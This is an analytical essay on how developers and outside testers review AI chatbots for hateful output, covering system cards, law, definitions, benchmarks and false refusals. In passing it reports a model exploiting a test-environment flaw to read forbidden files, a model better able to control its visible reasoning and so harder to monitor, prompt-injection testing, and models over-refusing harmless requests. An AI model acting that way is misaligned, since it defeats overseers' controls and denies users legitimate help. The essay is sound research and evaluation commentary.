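Companies that keep a model on their own computers can vary its safeguards instead of its size. Anthropic did this with the two versions of its September 2026 model. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those blocks for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. A company can also review a model before its own staff use it widely. OpenAI's Astra had to pass behavioural tests and go through a period of restricted use before the company let staff use it widely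 as a coding agent.

Many developers have written down how they make such decisions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework for their most advanced models in 2025. These frameworks deal mainly with catastrophes. One threshold in Anthropic's policy, for instance, is whether a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. The policy has no comparable threshold for hateful output, so whether a model is good enough in this respect remains a matter of judgement.

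### System cards

System cards grew out of model cards, a format that researchers proposed in 2019 for describing how a model was trained and where it should not be used. OpenAI's GPT-4 card, published in March 2023, made the longer system card widely known. More than 50 outside experts had tested the model, and the card showed replies from an early version next to replies from the released version, including replies to requests for hateful text. Readers could see what the safeguards had changed and what harmful content the released version still produced.

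The 2026 cards are much longer. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and states which form of the model Anthropic used for each test. Cards also change after publication. OpenAI published Astra's card on September 3, 2026, and revised it several times that month. OpenAI corrected medical test scores that a configuration error had distorted and added an appendix on dots, its new always-on agents. Citations of a card should therefore include the version's date.

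Critics can use a company's card to dispute its claims about a model. When OpenAI advertised Astra as the world's "most intelligent and aligned model", the news outlet Transformer used the company's own card to argue the opposite. According to the card, Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and better able to control what appears in its written reasoning. The critics could make this case within days because OpenAI had published the evidence, but they could not have used results from any test it left out.

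### Legal and voluntary duties

*The Only Way is Ethics* (Ungless, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024), a guide for researchers, contrasts the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, which is widely used but voluntary, with the European Union's AI Act, which is binding. The Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated September 2, one day before the system card. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them, including by deliberate attack, and reduce any "systemic" risks they find.

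A company can show that it meets these duties by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. Under the code, signatories should generally bring in independent evaluators for such models unless, for example, a model closely resembles one already found safe. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks and to report on their assessments when they release a new model.

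Neither law clearly covers hateful output. California counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. The European definition is wider and mentions fundamental rights, so large-scale hate speech might qualify, but the code singles out weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. A developer could therefore meet the most detailed assessment requirements while paying little attention to racist abuse.

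Outside testing has a similar bias. The research organisation METR examined whether Mythos 5.1 could speed up AI research, and the company Gray Swan tested whether hidden instructions in web pages or documents could hijack Astra. Both tests are useful, but neither is a full audit as Rauh and colleagues describe it, which may also cover a company's documents and decision-making.

### Whether people take reviews seriously

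Requiring a review can produce paperwork instead of thought. The best figures on this come from academic research. Researchers who submit papers to the main conferences on language processing must answer a checklist of 23 questions, including whether they discussed any potential risks of their work. EMNLP, one of the largest of these conferences, published the checklists for its accepted papers in 2025. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) extracted 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers and found three errors in a sample of 2,911 items that they compared with the originals.

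Jinnath and Zhao found that 53% of authors dismissed the question about risks. Authors who answer "no" to a question are supposed to explain why, and 2,074 such explanations from the conference's main track were examined. About 45% were blank or at most ten words long. The question about risks had the highest share of blanks, at 17.1%. Some authors also contradicted themselves, for instance by saying they had used no datasets or software and then describing the documentation for them. Jinnath and Zhao's main text reports this for 281 of 1,809 main-track papers (15.5%), but their abstract gives 6%.

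The 53% should be read with care because only 223 explanations for a "no" concerned risks, which suggests that most of the other authors had marked the question as not applicable. That may be a fair answer for a paper on Old Norse grammar, for example. Word counts are also a crude measure, because "We release no data" is a complete explanation in four words. The blanks and contradictions are harder to excuse, and the conference could prevent both with a better form. A company about to release a product has more at stake than these researchers, who were describing papers.

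Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, observed developers at one technology organisation, spending about 22 hours in meetings and conversations over eight months in 2023. The organisation had a dedicated responsible AI (RAI) team, templates and training, but developers mostly ignored them. One data scientist skipped the sections on fairness, and another team filled in the forms afterwards to show clients it had complied. Another developer, asked directly about possible concerns, immediately replied that the project had none. The researchers suspect that news coverage had taught developers to think fairness concerns only race and gender, so those whose data included neither felt exempt.

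In a later experiment, Nahar and colleagues asked 29 practitioners, most of them not especially interested in the subject, to look for harms in their own projects. Everyone first worked without help. For a second task, some read ordinary stories about harm, while others read stories designed to be surprising, concrete and severe. In one such story, maintenance software postpones repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anybody uses it, and the one employee who needs it is trapped for hours.

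| Second task | Minutes spent (first task) | Harms found (first task) | New categories of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories | 8.3 (7.5) | 1.31 (1.46) | 0.31 |
| Surprising stories | 16.6 (5.4) | 2.31 (1.31) | 1.38 |

The figures are averages per person. Extra minutes can reflect confusion as well as thought, but the surprising stories also led people to find more harms, and more kinds of harm. The study was small, with a researcher present throughout, and it can't show whether the interest lasted. It does suggest that the developers' indifference could change. The organisation had offered them procedures, but they lacked a reason to believe that their own software could hurt someone.

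### Developers as judges of their own products

According to Derczynski and colleagues, standard procedures and open reporting can reduce a developer's conflict of interest but not remove it. The conflict matters even if nobody lies, because the developer chooses which harms to test, how many attempts to allow an attacker and how to classify a borderline reply, and there is often a defensible choice that favours release.

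Developers can argue that only they have full access before release. An outsider who can only type questions into the finished product would miss a good deal. Anthropic can examine versions of a model from different points in training, including a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, to gauge what the model might do if its safeguards failed. OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also built tests from real users' conversations, which it could hardly share with outsiders.

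Developers' access to their own models is a strong argument for having them run their own tests, but they can share that access, so it only weakly supports leaving the judgement to them. Anthropic already lets outside evaluators test versions with and without training against harmful output, and considers their findings when deciding whether to launch. During such testing, a partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as minor and published it.

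Neumann and Singh point out that each company in the chain typically sees only the components it manages. The firm that trained the model behind the history tutor may know nothing about the publisher's system prompt, archive or filter, and the publisher doesn't know what text the model was trained on. Each has to review its own part, and somebody has to test the model and the publisher's components together.

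A better arrangement would let outsiders choose some of the tests, give them enough access to run those tests, and let them publish the results without the company's approval. An evaluator whom the company selects and pays may be reluctant to offend it. Developers have reasons to hesitate, such as the risk of a model being stolen or users' privacy being violated. Secrecy is a serious concern in testing for dangerous biology, but it is a much weaker excuse for keeping outsiders from testing for hate speech. An outside team can do that through an ordinary chat window a few weeks before release, without seeing the weights or any user's data.

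## What counts as generating hate speech

Before an outside team can count a chatbot's hateful replies, its members have to agree on which replies are hateful. Most people would agree that a reply calling for violence against a religious minority is hateful, but they may disagree about a translated insult, a villain's speech in a novel or a prejudiced paragraph in polite language. Whether a model passes may depend on how the team classifies such cases.

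### Four ways to define it

Philosophers and lawyers have not agreed on one definition of hate speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* uses a scheme by the legal scholar Robert Post to sort the proposed definitions into four groups. They define hate speech by the words it uses, the ideas it conveys, the harm it causes or its attack on dignity.

Defining hate speech by its words is the easiest approach to automate, since a program only needs a list of slurs. But this definition misses a slogan that tells an ethnic group to leave the country without using a slur, and it counts members of a group who use a slur among themselves. Defining hate speech by its ideas covers the slogan, but requires separating hateful ideas from merely contentious ones. Post suggests relying on a society's norms of civility, though a small minority has little influence over those norms.

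If hate speech is defined by the harm it causes, the definition depends on what happens after people read the text, which a reviewer can't observe before release. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends a definition based on dignity, in which hate speech undermines people's standing as equals with the same rights. That definition may be too broad, because people sometimes question a group's standing in heated political arguments too.

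The philosopher Alexander Brown thinks it is futile to look for a single definition of hate speech because the term has a family of meanings. Post advises choosing a definition for what it will achieve and checking its drawbacks. A reviewer has to judge text that hardly anyone has read yet, so definitions based on ideas or dignity are more useful to her than those based on harm or a list of words. She can count a reply as hate speech if it attacks or degrades people because of a group characteristic, whatever words it uses, and consider the likely harm when she decides how serious it is.

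### Profanity, toxicity, stereotypes and incitement

A user who swears at a printer is not producing hate speech, because the swearing attacks nobody. People can also write hate speech without using swear words. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) gave its survey participants a similar distinction. It defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards people because of a protected attribute, such as race or religion, and offensive language as language that contains offensive terms but targets no particular group.

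"Toxicity" usually means whatever a particular classifier measures. Lee and Lee, in *Towards Safe and Ethical AI*, describe how Perspective, a widely used classifier, was trained. People rated online comments as toxic if they found them rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. If six out of ten raters called a comment toxic, Perspective was trained to give it a score of 0.6. The score therefore estimates the share of readers who would object to a comment, not how strongly they would object. A crude joke about somebody's cooking and a call for a massacre could both score 0.9. A polite argument for taking the vote away from one religious group might score much lower than either, although it is hate speech and the joke is not.

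The raters' backgrounds affect the scores. Bender's lecture slides *Societal Impacts of Language Technology* (2024) cite evidence that raters from outside a community are more likely to label its way of speaking as offensive. This may help explain why toxicity filters wrongly flag African American English.

A stereotype is a generalisation about a group, and it need not be hostile. Bender distinguishes stereotyping from denigration. Her example of stereotyping is online advertising that suggested people with Black-sounding names had been arrested, and her example of denigration is Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Developers also test for the two separately. In one test that Lee and Lee describe, the model reads a short story about, say, a Jewish person and a Protestant, and then has to answer which of them did something. If the story doesn't contain the answer, the model should reply that it is unknown.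 Scores range from −1, if the model's answers always contradict the stereotype, to 1, if they always reinforce it. A model could score zero and still write a hateful speech when a user asks for one.

Incitement urges an audience to do something, such as attack a mosque. Much hate speech only expresses contempt, and some incitement, such as urging a crowd to burn down a bank, doesn't involve group characteristics. The law generally treats incitement more severely than contempt, but countries disagree about where incitement begins.

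### The United Nations, Germany and the United States

The United Nations' 2019 *Strategy and Plan of Action on Hate Speech* uses a working definition that covers any communication, in speech, writing or behaviour, that attacks a person or group, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, on the basis of who they are. This includes their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent, gender or another identity factor. The definition does not require violence, an audience or a hateful motive, and it is not a law. According to the same document, international law prohibits incitement to discrimination, hostility and violence rather than hate speech as such.

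Section 130 of the German Criminal Code is narrower and sets a penalty of three months to five years in prison for two kinds of conduct, when carried out in a manner suited to disturbing the public peace. The first is inciting hatred against a national, racial, religious or ethnic group, or calling for violent or arbitrary measures against it. The second is violating the human dignity of others by insulting, maliciously maligning or defaming them because they belong to such a group.

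Spreading such content is a separate offence, punishable by up to three years in prison. The offence also covers producing the content in order to spread it, so a user who has a chatbot write 500 leaflets for distribution may commit a crime before anyone receives one. Supplying the content to just one person under 18 can also be an offence, which matters for a product like the hypothetical history tutor for fourteen-year-olds. This offence has exceptions for teaching, research, art and reporting on history or current events.

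In the United States, the First Amendment protects most hate speech from the government. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on registering disparaging names as trademarks. Justice Samuel Alito called speech that demeans people on the basis of race, religion or similar grounds hateful, but wrote that the country's proudest boast is to protect "the thought that we hate". *Supreme Court unanimously reaffirms*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, pointed out that Justice Anthony Kennedy agreed in a separate opinion that such speech is protected. The government may still punish some speech, including true threats. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), it may punish a speaker for advocating lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and the words are likely to cause it.

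Suppose a chatbot writes an article describing an ethnic minority as criminals by nature and demanding that the town expel them, and a user posts it. The article is hate speech under the United Nations' definition. The user could face prosecution in Germany but probably not in the United States, because an article on a website rarely produces imminent violence. American law still does not require the developer to let its model write the article, because the First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. A developer that releases one model worldwide therefore has to choose its own standard, and allowing anything legal in the United States would be a very low standard for a homework tutor.

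### Harm, dignity and complicity

People may object to a chatbot's hateful reply for different reasons, one of which is that it harms the people it targets. Philosophers distinguish abuse directed at a person from propaganda that members of one group write for each other. A chatbot can produce the first by insulting a pupil and the second by drafting a pamphlet. Targets may suffer fear and stress, and some change how they behave in public to avoid more abuse. In interviews by Katharine Gelber and Luke McNamara, people who had experienced racism described its effects as lasting. They often could not separate the two kinds of speech, since a pamphlet can feel like a personal attack to a target who finds it.

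The second wrong is the insult to dignity. Waldron focuses mainly on public hate speech, which he compares to a "slow-acting poison" because each poster or flyer weakens people's assurance that others regard them as equals. Bousquet, in *Words That Harm*, defends this approach but acknowledges that its supporters must show that hate speech can erode dignity and that regulation can protect it.

The philosopher Mary Kate McGowan avoids part of that problem by arguing that some hate speech is an act of discrimination, like a hotel sign that excludes Black guests. The argument doesn't fit most chatbot replies because a private reply, unlike the sign, sets no rule for anyone. But it fits well if a letting agency's chatbot tells people of one ethnicity not to apply.

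Finally, the model may help a hateful user. This wrong is a form of complicity, and how serious it is depends on what the user gains. A user gains little from one insult he could have typed himself, but far more from 10,000 varied posts in six languages.

These wrongs come apart once a reviewer looks at what exactly the model did:

| What the model does | Harm to targets | Insult to dignity | Help to a hateful user |
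|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers hateful text | Yes, if a target reads it | Yes | No, nobody asked for it |
| Writes it on request | Once the user spreads it | Yes | Yes |
| Agrees with a hateful claim | Indirect | Yes | Encouragement |
| Quotes it | Possible | Not if it attributes the words and gives context | Little, the text already exists |
| Translates it | Possible | No | Yes, if he wants new readers |
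| Classifies it | No | No | Little, unless he is testing what a filter misses |
| Rewrites it politely | Possibly more, as it travels further | Yes, if the claim survives | Often a great deal |
| Puts it in a villain's mouth | Possible | Depends on the story | Yes, if the speech works without the story |
| Produces examples to train a detector | Only if they leak | No | Only if he obtains them |

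Hateful text that a model produces unprompted can't be justified, because nobody wanted it and the reader may be its target. Testers can easily miss it when a model agrees with a user's hateful claim, because the reply may be short and contain no offensive words. For example, if a user writes that a certain minority ruins every neighbourhood and the model replies that many people share this understandable concern, the model has endorsed the claim, but checking the reply against a list of banned words won't catch it.

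The case for allowing quotation rests on the distinction between using words and mentioning them. *Conceptual Frontiers in the Understanding of Hate Speech*, an academic book, relies on it to justify printing examples, though its authors still hope nobody will copy them for hateful purposes. Some philosophers think the prohibition on slurs covers mentions too. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp replies that a reporter can sometimes confine the offence to the person whose views she is reporting. A model can usually avoid the problem by describing a slur instead of printing it, but not when a court interpreter needs the exact words, because softening a threat in translation would falsify the evidence.

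Users may ask a model to make a hateful text polite for two very different reasons. A tenant may ask it to remove remarks about his neighbours' ethnicity from a noise complaint. The model should help, because the edit removes the hateful content. Another user may ask it to keep the claim that his neighbours' whole ethnic group is subhuman, but word it so that moderators let it through. The result would contain no offensive words and might do more damage than his draft.

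When a model writes a hateful speech for a fictional character, the reviewer can ask whether it would work equally well at a real rally. A novelist who needs a frightening villain can write one who threatens, lies and is interrupted by characters who know better. She seldom needs a long, polished argument that nobody challenges. Researchers who train hate speech detectors need realistic examples, often thousands of them, and refusing to generate these can leave the people targeted by hate speech less protected. The developer can reduce the risk by supplying the examples only to researchers it has vetted, who store them securely.

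### Hard cases

In the dispute that led to *Matal v. Tam*, Simon Tam and his band wanted to take a derogatory term for people of Asian descent as their name in order to erase its negative connotations, according to SCOTUSblog. A word list would count the name as hate speech, but a definition based on ideas or dignity would not, because the band was rejecting the insult. Unlike the band, a model belongs to no ethnic group, and it usually can't verify its user's ethnicity. It could still help the band edit lyrics containing the word, or explain the court case, without applying the word to a stranger on its own initiative. Refusing to discuss the band at all would mainly fail the people a rule against hate speech is supposed to protect.

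If a historian asks why a piece of 1930s propaganda persuaded people, the model can describe the images, quote short passages with their source and explain which fears the propagandists exploited. The German exceptions for teaching and research reflect the value of such work. If the historian then asks for a new leaflet in the same style for today's voters, his purpose may be just as good, but an extremist could use the leaflet just as well. An annotated copy of the original would usually serve the historian better.

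An essay that gives equal space to both sides of whether one ethnic group is naturally inferior does the harm Waldron describes, even if every sentence is courteous, because it treats the group's equality as an open question. If a student asks for one, the model could instead explain who has made the claim, what they used it to justify and what is wrong with their evidence. But the model should write a balanced essay on whether to admit fewer immigrants if the student asks, because people can argue about immigration without denying anyone's equal standing, even though some do deny it. A reviewer who counted every essay on immigration as hateful would be taking sides in ordinary politics.

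Coded language sounds harmless to most listeners but carries a hostile meaning for some. The philosopher Jennifer Saul discusses a 1988 American campaign advertisement about a Black prisoner who committed violent crimes while on leave. The advertisement did not mention race, but many viewers saw an appeal to racial fear. Reporters who replayed it spread the same association without meaning to, which Saul calls an unintentional dogwhistle. According to JUSTICE, the journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, conspiracy stories that reinforce resentment of Jews may fall under section 130 of Germany's criminal code even if they incite violence only implicitly.

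A model trained on the web can pick up a code as the reporters did, so testers need people who know the codes. Saul also notes that the advertisement lost some of its effect once critics brought up race. This is a good reason to let a model explain what a coded phrase means, but a list of codes that moderators haven't noticed yet would help extremists more than anyone else.

### Whether a machine without intentions can commit hate speech

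A developer might object that a language model cannot commit hate speech, because hate speech expresses hatred and only someone with a mind can do that. On this view, the model has no hatred or intentions. It samples words according to probabilities, so its output is not an attack.

The law partly supports the objection. German criminal law punishes only intentional acts unless a provision mentions negligence, and section 130 does not. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in threat cases to show that the speaker had some understanding that the statements were threatening. A model could not meet either standard, though nobody proposes criminal punishment for models.

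But "expresses hatred" can refer to the speaker's state of mind or to the effect the words are likely to have on an audience. Only the first reading excludes a machine. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) accepts that language systems have no intentions and defines the meaning of their output by how people understand it. A pupil who reads that her religion makes her vermin understands the sentence. She might be less hurt if she knows that no person meant it, just as people forgive a foreigner who doesn't know that a word is a slur. But once somebody posts the text elsewhere, readers may not know where it came from. Bender warns that people mistake generated text for statements that a person has publicly committed to.

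Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that the people and companies that design, deploy and use an AI program are always the ones responsible for it. They say the law should hold them to objective standards such as reasonable care, because otherwise a company could escape liability by replacing an employee with a machine. Courts consider a human speaker's state of mind partly to avoid frightening people out of lawful speech. That reason doesn't apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened.

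In cases of defamation, Ayres and Balkin compare a language model to a defectively designed product rather than a reckless journalist. Its designers should choose training text carefully, filter and test the output, fix new problems and prepare for foreseeable misuse. If one company trains the model, another adapts it and a third offers it to the public, each company's duty depends on its role. A person who deliberately prompts the model for defamatory text and publishes it is responsible under ordinary defamation law.

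Ayres and Balkin's argument establishes more about moral responsibility for hate speech than about legal liability. Defamation is unlawful in the United States, but most hate speech is not, so even a careless developer may not be legally liable for it. They also give too little attention to people who write with a model's help. Developers who fear lawsuits may block historians and novelists along with propagandists. Ayres and Balkin answer that listeners' rights do not normally give speech more protection than speakers' rights do. That answer is fair for text that would be unlawful whoever wrote it, but it does little to protect lawful writing that a nervous company suppresses.

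Some lawyers would go further in treating the machine as an agent. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) cite experiments in which autonomous AI agents kept pursuing goals and developed strategies. They propose factors for deciding when the law should treat such conduct as intentional, without making the agent a legal person. These factors could matter for an agent that runs a harassment campaign for weeks. Reviewers don't need them for an AI tutor that insults a pupil. Neither the pupil's conduct nor any intent by the tutor is at issue, and the companies that built and sold the tutor could have tested it first.

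## Measuring hateful output and false refusals

To test the history tutor for hateful replies, its publisher has to decide which prompts to send, how many replies to collect, who judges them and how to turn the judgements into a score. A tutor that refused everything would get the best score, so the publisher also has to measure false refusals by sending harmless prompts that resemble hateful ones and counting how many the tutor refuses.

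### How a test is built

The best-known early test is RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues published in 2020. They collected more than 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and cut each one in half. The model completes the sentence, and the classifier Perspective estimates the probability that the result is toxic. Lee and Lee explain that a completion counts as toxic if that probability is above 50%. By that standard, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time. But few people type half a sentence into a chatbot, and Perspective can miss politely worded hate speech.

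ToxiGen, from 2022, includes hostility without slurs. A language model wrote its statements about 13 groups, such as Muslims, women and people with physical disabilities. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) used 250,951 of them, about half toxic and half harmless, so it could count both kinds of error. In April 2024 MLCommons, a consortium of companies, universities and research organisations, released a trial benchmark written as requests. Its developers produced 43,090 prompts, 27,250 of them about hate, by inserting short descriptions of harmful acts or opinions into sentence templates. However, a tester learns much less from a thousand variations on one template than from a thousand separate ideas.

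Developers may train on a published benchmark, deliberately or not, and the model's score can then overstate how well it handles new prompts. MLCommons planned to keep some prompts secret for this reason. Fixed prompts also don't test how a model responds when a person adapts to a refusal, so reviewers need red teaming as well.

The number of replies collected per prompt also affects what a test finds. Al Hasan and Biswas set the temperature to zero, so the software always picked the most probable next word. This makes the test easy for other researchers to repeat. But if one in twenty of a model's replies to a prompt is hateful at its normal temperature, a tester who collects only the temperature-zero reply may never see a hateful one.

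Testers usually have another model classify the replies. MLCommons used Llama Guard, a classifier by Meta, and had three people check 1,320 of its decisions on all kinds of harm. They agreed with it on 358 of the 660 replies it had called unsafe, and considered 88 of the 660 it had called safe to be unsafe. If the same proportions held in a test of 10,000 replies in which Llama Guard flagged 200, about 108 of the flagged replies would be unsafe, and so would about 1,300 of the other 9,800. The tester would report a rate of 2% when the true rate was about 14%. The proportions would differ for another set of replies, so in each test people have to check some of the replies that the classifier passed, as well as some that it flagged.

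Finally, the results depend on what counts as a pass. OpenAI's main measure, "not_unsafe", passes any reply that does not break the company's content policy. If a pupil asks the tutor why the Nazis hated Jews and the tutor declines to answer, the refusal passes. A stricter rule might require a useful answer, or fail a prompt if even one of 25 replies to it is hateful.

If none of 10,000 test replies is hateful, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 300,000 hateful replies in a billion. To lower that limit to 1,000, the publisher would need three million test replies with no hateful ones. Both figures assume that the judge catches every hateful reply. If the judge misses half of them, the limit from 10,000 test replies doubles from 300,000 to 600,000.

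### Hate scores in system cards

In an update from August 2026, OpenAI published these scores from its benchmark of difficult conversations, where 1 means that no reply broke its policy:

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.982 | 0.965 |
| Extremism | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.906 | 0.925 |

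The gap between Sol's and Luna's hate scores may be too small to show that Sol is less hateful. The hate scores match a set of 57 prompts with no failures, one failure (56/57 = 0.982) or two (55/57 = 0.965), and the extremism scores match 53 prompts with three, four or five failures. These set sizes are inferred from the decimals, and multiples of them would fit as well. If the sets are that small, Sol and Luna differ by a single reply about hate, and even a perfect score would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 5% on prompts of this difficulty. OpenAI also warns against comparing scores from different system cards, because its policies, judges and prompts change.

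Anthropic publishes rates for both errors. In August 2025, it reported that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless replies to 98.76% of harmful requests and refused 0.08% of harmless ones. The figures for its predecessor, Opus 4, were 97.27% and 0.05%. These totals combine many kinds of harm, so little can be learned from them about hate speech. For example, according to *Section 8*, an outside summary of a 2026 Anthropic card, Claude Mythos Preview gave harmless replies to 97.84% of harmful requests, compared with 99.27% for Claude Opus 4.6, but almost all of the difference came from questions about illegal drugs.

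The low refusal rates also depend on which harmless prompts the testers chose. Any model will answer a request for a cake recipe, but some will refuse to explain a racist cartoon. A rate of 0.08% is impressive only if the testers used prompts like the second.

Developers can reduce both errors at once. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. Anthropic reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest false refusal rates of any recent model while giving harmless replies to most harmful requests.

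### The Anti-Defamation League's index

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation founded in 1913 to fight antisemitism, published an index of six companies' models in January 2026. According to ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026), researchers held more than 25,000 chats with them between August and October 2025. They imitated ordinary users rather than people trying to defeat the safeguards. The scores out of 100, listed in JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem*, were:

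| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude | 80 |
| ChatGPT | 57 |
| DeepSeek | 50 |
| Gemini | 49 |
| Llama | 31 |
| Grok | 21 |

ADL sorted its material into "anti-Jewish", "anti-Zionist" and "extremist" content and presented each kind in five ways, making 15 tests: as survey questions, open-ended prompts, longer conversations, documents to summarise and images to interpret. Grok did very well on the survey questions about Jews and Zionism but scored zero on five of the 15 tests, as Gizmodo's *The CEO of the ADL Said Elon Musk Is the ‘Henry Ford’* reported. A tester who relied on survey questions would have greatly overrated it. On average, the six models did best on the survey questions and worst on summaries.

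ADL's scores measure how well a model recognised a hateful claim and argued against it, not how often it produced hate speech. In one test, researchers gave the model an article denying the Holocaust and asked for a summary and supporting talking points. Daniel Kelley of ADL told JNS that a model scored higher if it refused and explained why, and lower if it complied. Some models wrote plainly antisemitic text, such as a video script blaming Jewish-controlled banks for every economic collapse. But a model could also lose points for summarising a hateful document without saying that its claims were false. A content moderator may want such a summary, but a pupil who found the article online needs the correction. ADL's rule is reasonable for a chatbot that anyone can use, because one sentence of correction barely inconveniences the moderator.

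The "anti-Zionist" category is harder to defend as a measure of hate. ADL says it covers antisemitism aimed at Zionists or Zionism, and some of the material clearly qualifies, such as a magazine cover accusing Zionists of carrying out the attacks of September 11, 2001. But people disagree about where opposition to Zionism becomes hatred of Jews. The argument that Israelis and Palestinians should share one state with equal rights is a political position, and a model that treated it as bigotry would be politically biased. Gizmodo also noted that antisemitism and anti-Zionism are different. Readers who distrust the category can look separately at the anti-Jewish results, where the models generally did better.

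The models were also fairly old by the time the results were available. ADL tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 and a version of Grok. It labels the index a beta version and says that newer models might produce different results. The ranking is therefore a poor guide for a school choosing a chatbot in December 2026, but it is worth testing any new model for the weakness in document summaries.

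### The same questions in Persian

ADL tested newer models in March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran. ADL's *Lost in Translation* compares how GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 replied to eight prompts in English and Persian. ADL sent each prompt to each model ten times in each language. That makes 640 replies (8 × 10 × 4 × 2), although ADL reports 800.

All four models rejected antisemitic claims less clearly in Persian than in English. One prompt used the word "Jewlike" to describe American behaviour towards Iran. Gemini's English replies called the word antisemitic, but its Persian replies mostly discussed strategy and national interests. Persian has a common adjective with this meaning. Speakers know it is derogatory but use it so routinely that a model trained on Persian text may learn to treat it as unremarkable. When ADL asked whether President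 Trump was a puppet for the Jews, Grok's English replies said there was no credible evidence that he was, but one of its Persian replies said only that he was not a puppet "in the strictest sense".

The Persian replies were also worse in ways unrelated to hate. ChatGPT's English replies contained nearly 300 links, while its Persian replies contained none. When replying in Persian, some models also seemed to lack the information that the war had begun. ADL rightly separates these gaps in knowledge from the failure to recognise a slur, since a developer would have to fix the two problems differently.

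ADL's researchers read the Persian replies in a machine translation by Gemini, and a native speaker checked a random sample of only 20. Nobody counted how many replies failed, so the study supports the direction of the difference but not its size. Even so, it shows why a good result in English doesn't guarantee one in other languages. According to *Section 8*, Anthropic found only minimal differences in how Mythos Preview handled harmful requests in seven languages, including Arabic and Hindi but not Persian. However, a model that reliably refuses to write abuse in a language may still overlook an insult in a user's question.

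### Prejudice that no single reply reveals

Every test described so far evaluates replies one at a time. Gilead and Gutman (2026), in *From Myth to Model*, looked for prejudice that appears only when comparing many replies. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo invent 252 American names, one Jewish and one non-Jewish for each sex at every age from 18 to 80. They then had the model take the role of a novelist good at matching names to characters and write a biography of about 100 words for each name (The Jerusalem Post, *Israeli study finds that AI regurgitates antisemitic stereotypes*).

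The researchers removed the names and all references to religion, then asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and 378 people to rate the characters. Characters originally given Jewish names were rated as more intelligent, assertive and privileged, but less warm and likable. This matches an old stereotype of Jews as capable and cold. Gilead and Gutman found the same pattern with DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral. A hate speech filter would have passed all of these biographies, because describing a man as an ambitious financial analyst is not an insult.

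The human ratings are the strongest part of the study, since the readers didn't know which names had produced which biographies. The prompt was less neutral, because a novelist who chooses names to suit characters is likely to use stereotypes. A model playing a novelist may therefore produce more prejudiced text than it would when writing a reference for a real employee. A later step, in which the models matched the trait profiles to fictional characters such as Walter White and Michael Corleone, is weaker still. The researchers then told the models that the study was about prejudice and asked which social groups people associate with those characters' traits. All three models answered Jews, according to The Times of Israel's *AI models are absorbing antisemitism from humans, study says*. This shows that the models have learned the stereotype, but any model must learn it to be able to explain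 antisemitism.

In Tel Aviv University's *What's in a Name?* (2026), Gutman says researchers could extract a similar portrait of any group. The publisher of the history tutor could use this method by asking for short descriptions of two hundred medieval merchants, half with Jewish names, then removing the names and having teachers rate the characters' honesty.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

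Online forum moderators sometimes want to remove the abuse from a comment but keep its point. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to detoxify text while preserving its original meaning. Most of the models were small and none were recent; they included GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1. The researchers also counted a reply as a refusal if the model detoxified the text but added moral advice.

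| Collection of hateful or offensive texts | Lowest refusal rate | Highest refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | 3.7% (Mixtral) | 20.1% (Gemma 3 27B) |
| Davidson | 2.7% (Qwen 3 30B) | 16.9% (Mistral) |
| HateXplain | Not given in the text | 32.5% (Mixtral) |

Mixtral refused least often on one collection and most often on another, so a single refusal rate means little unless the tester names the prompts. Im and colleagues suggest that HateXplain caused more refusals because its texts mention many more social groups. Hostile meaning seemed to matter more than swear words, which appeared in only about a fifth of the refused HateXplain texts.

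A Microsoft model, Phi-4, decided which replies were refusals. On a sample of 200 it agreed with one human checker 83.5% of the time. Phi-4 had flagged exactly half of the sample, so someone answering at random would have agreed with it half the time. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for such chance agreement:

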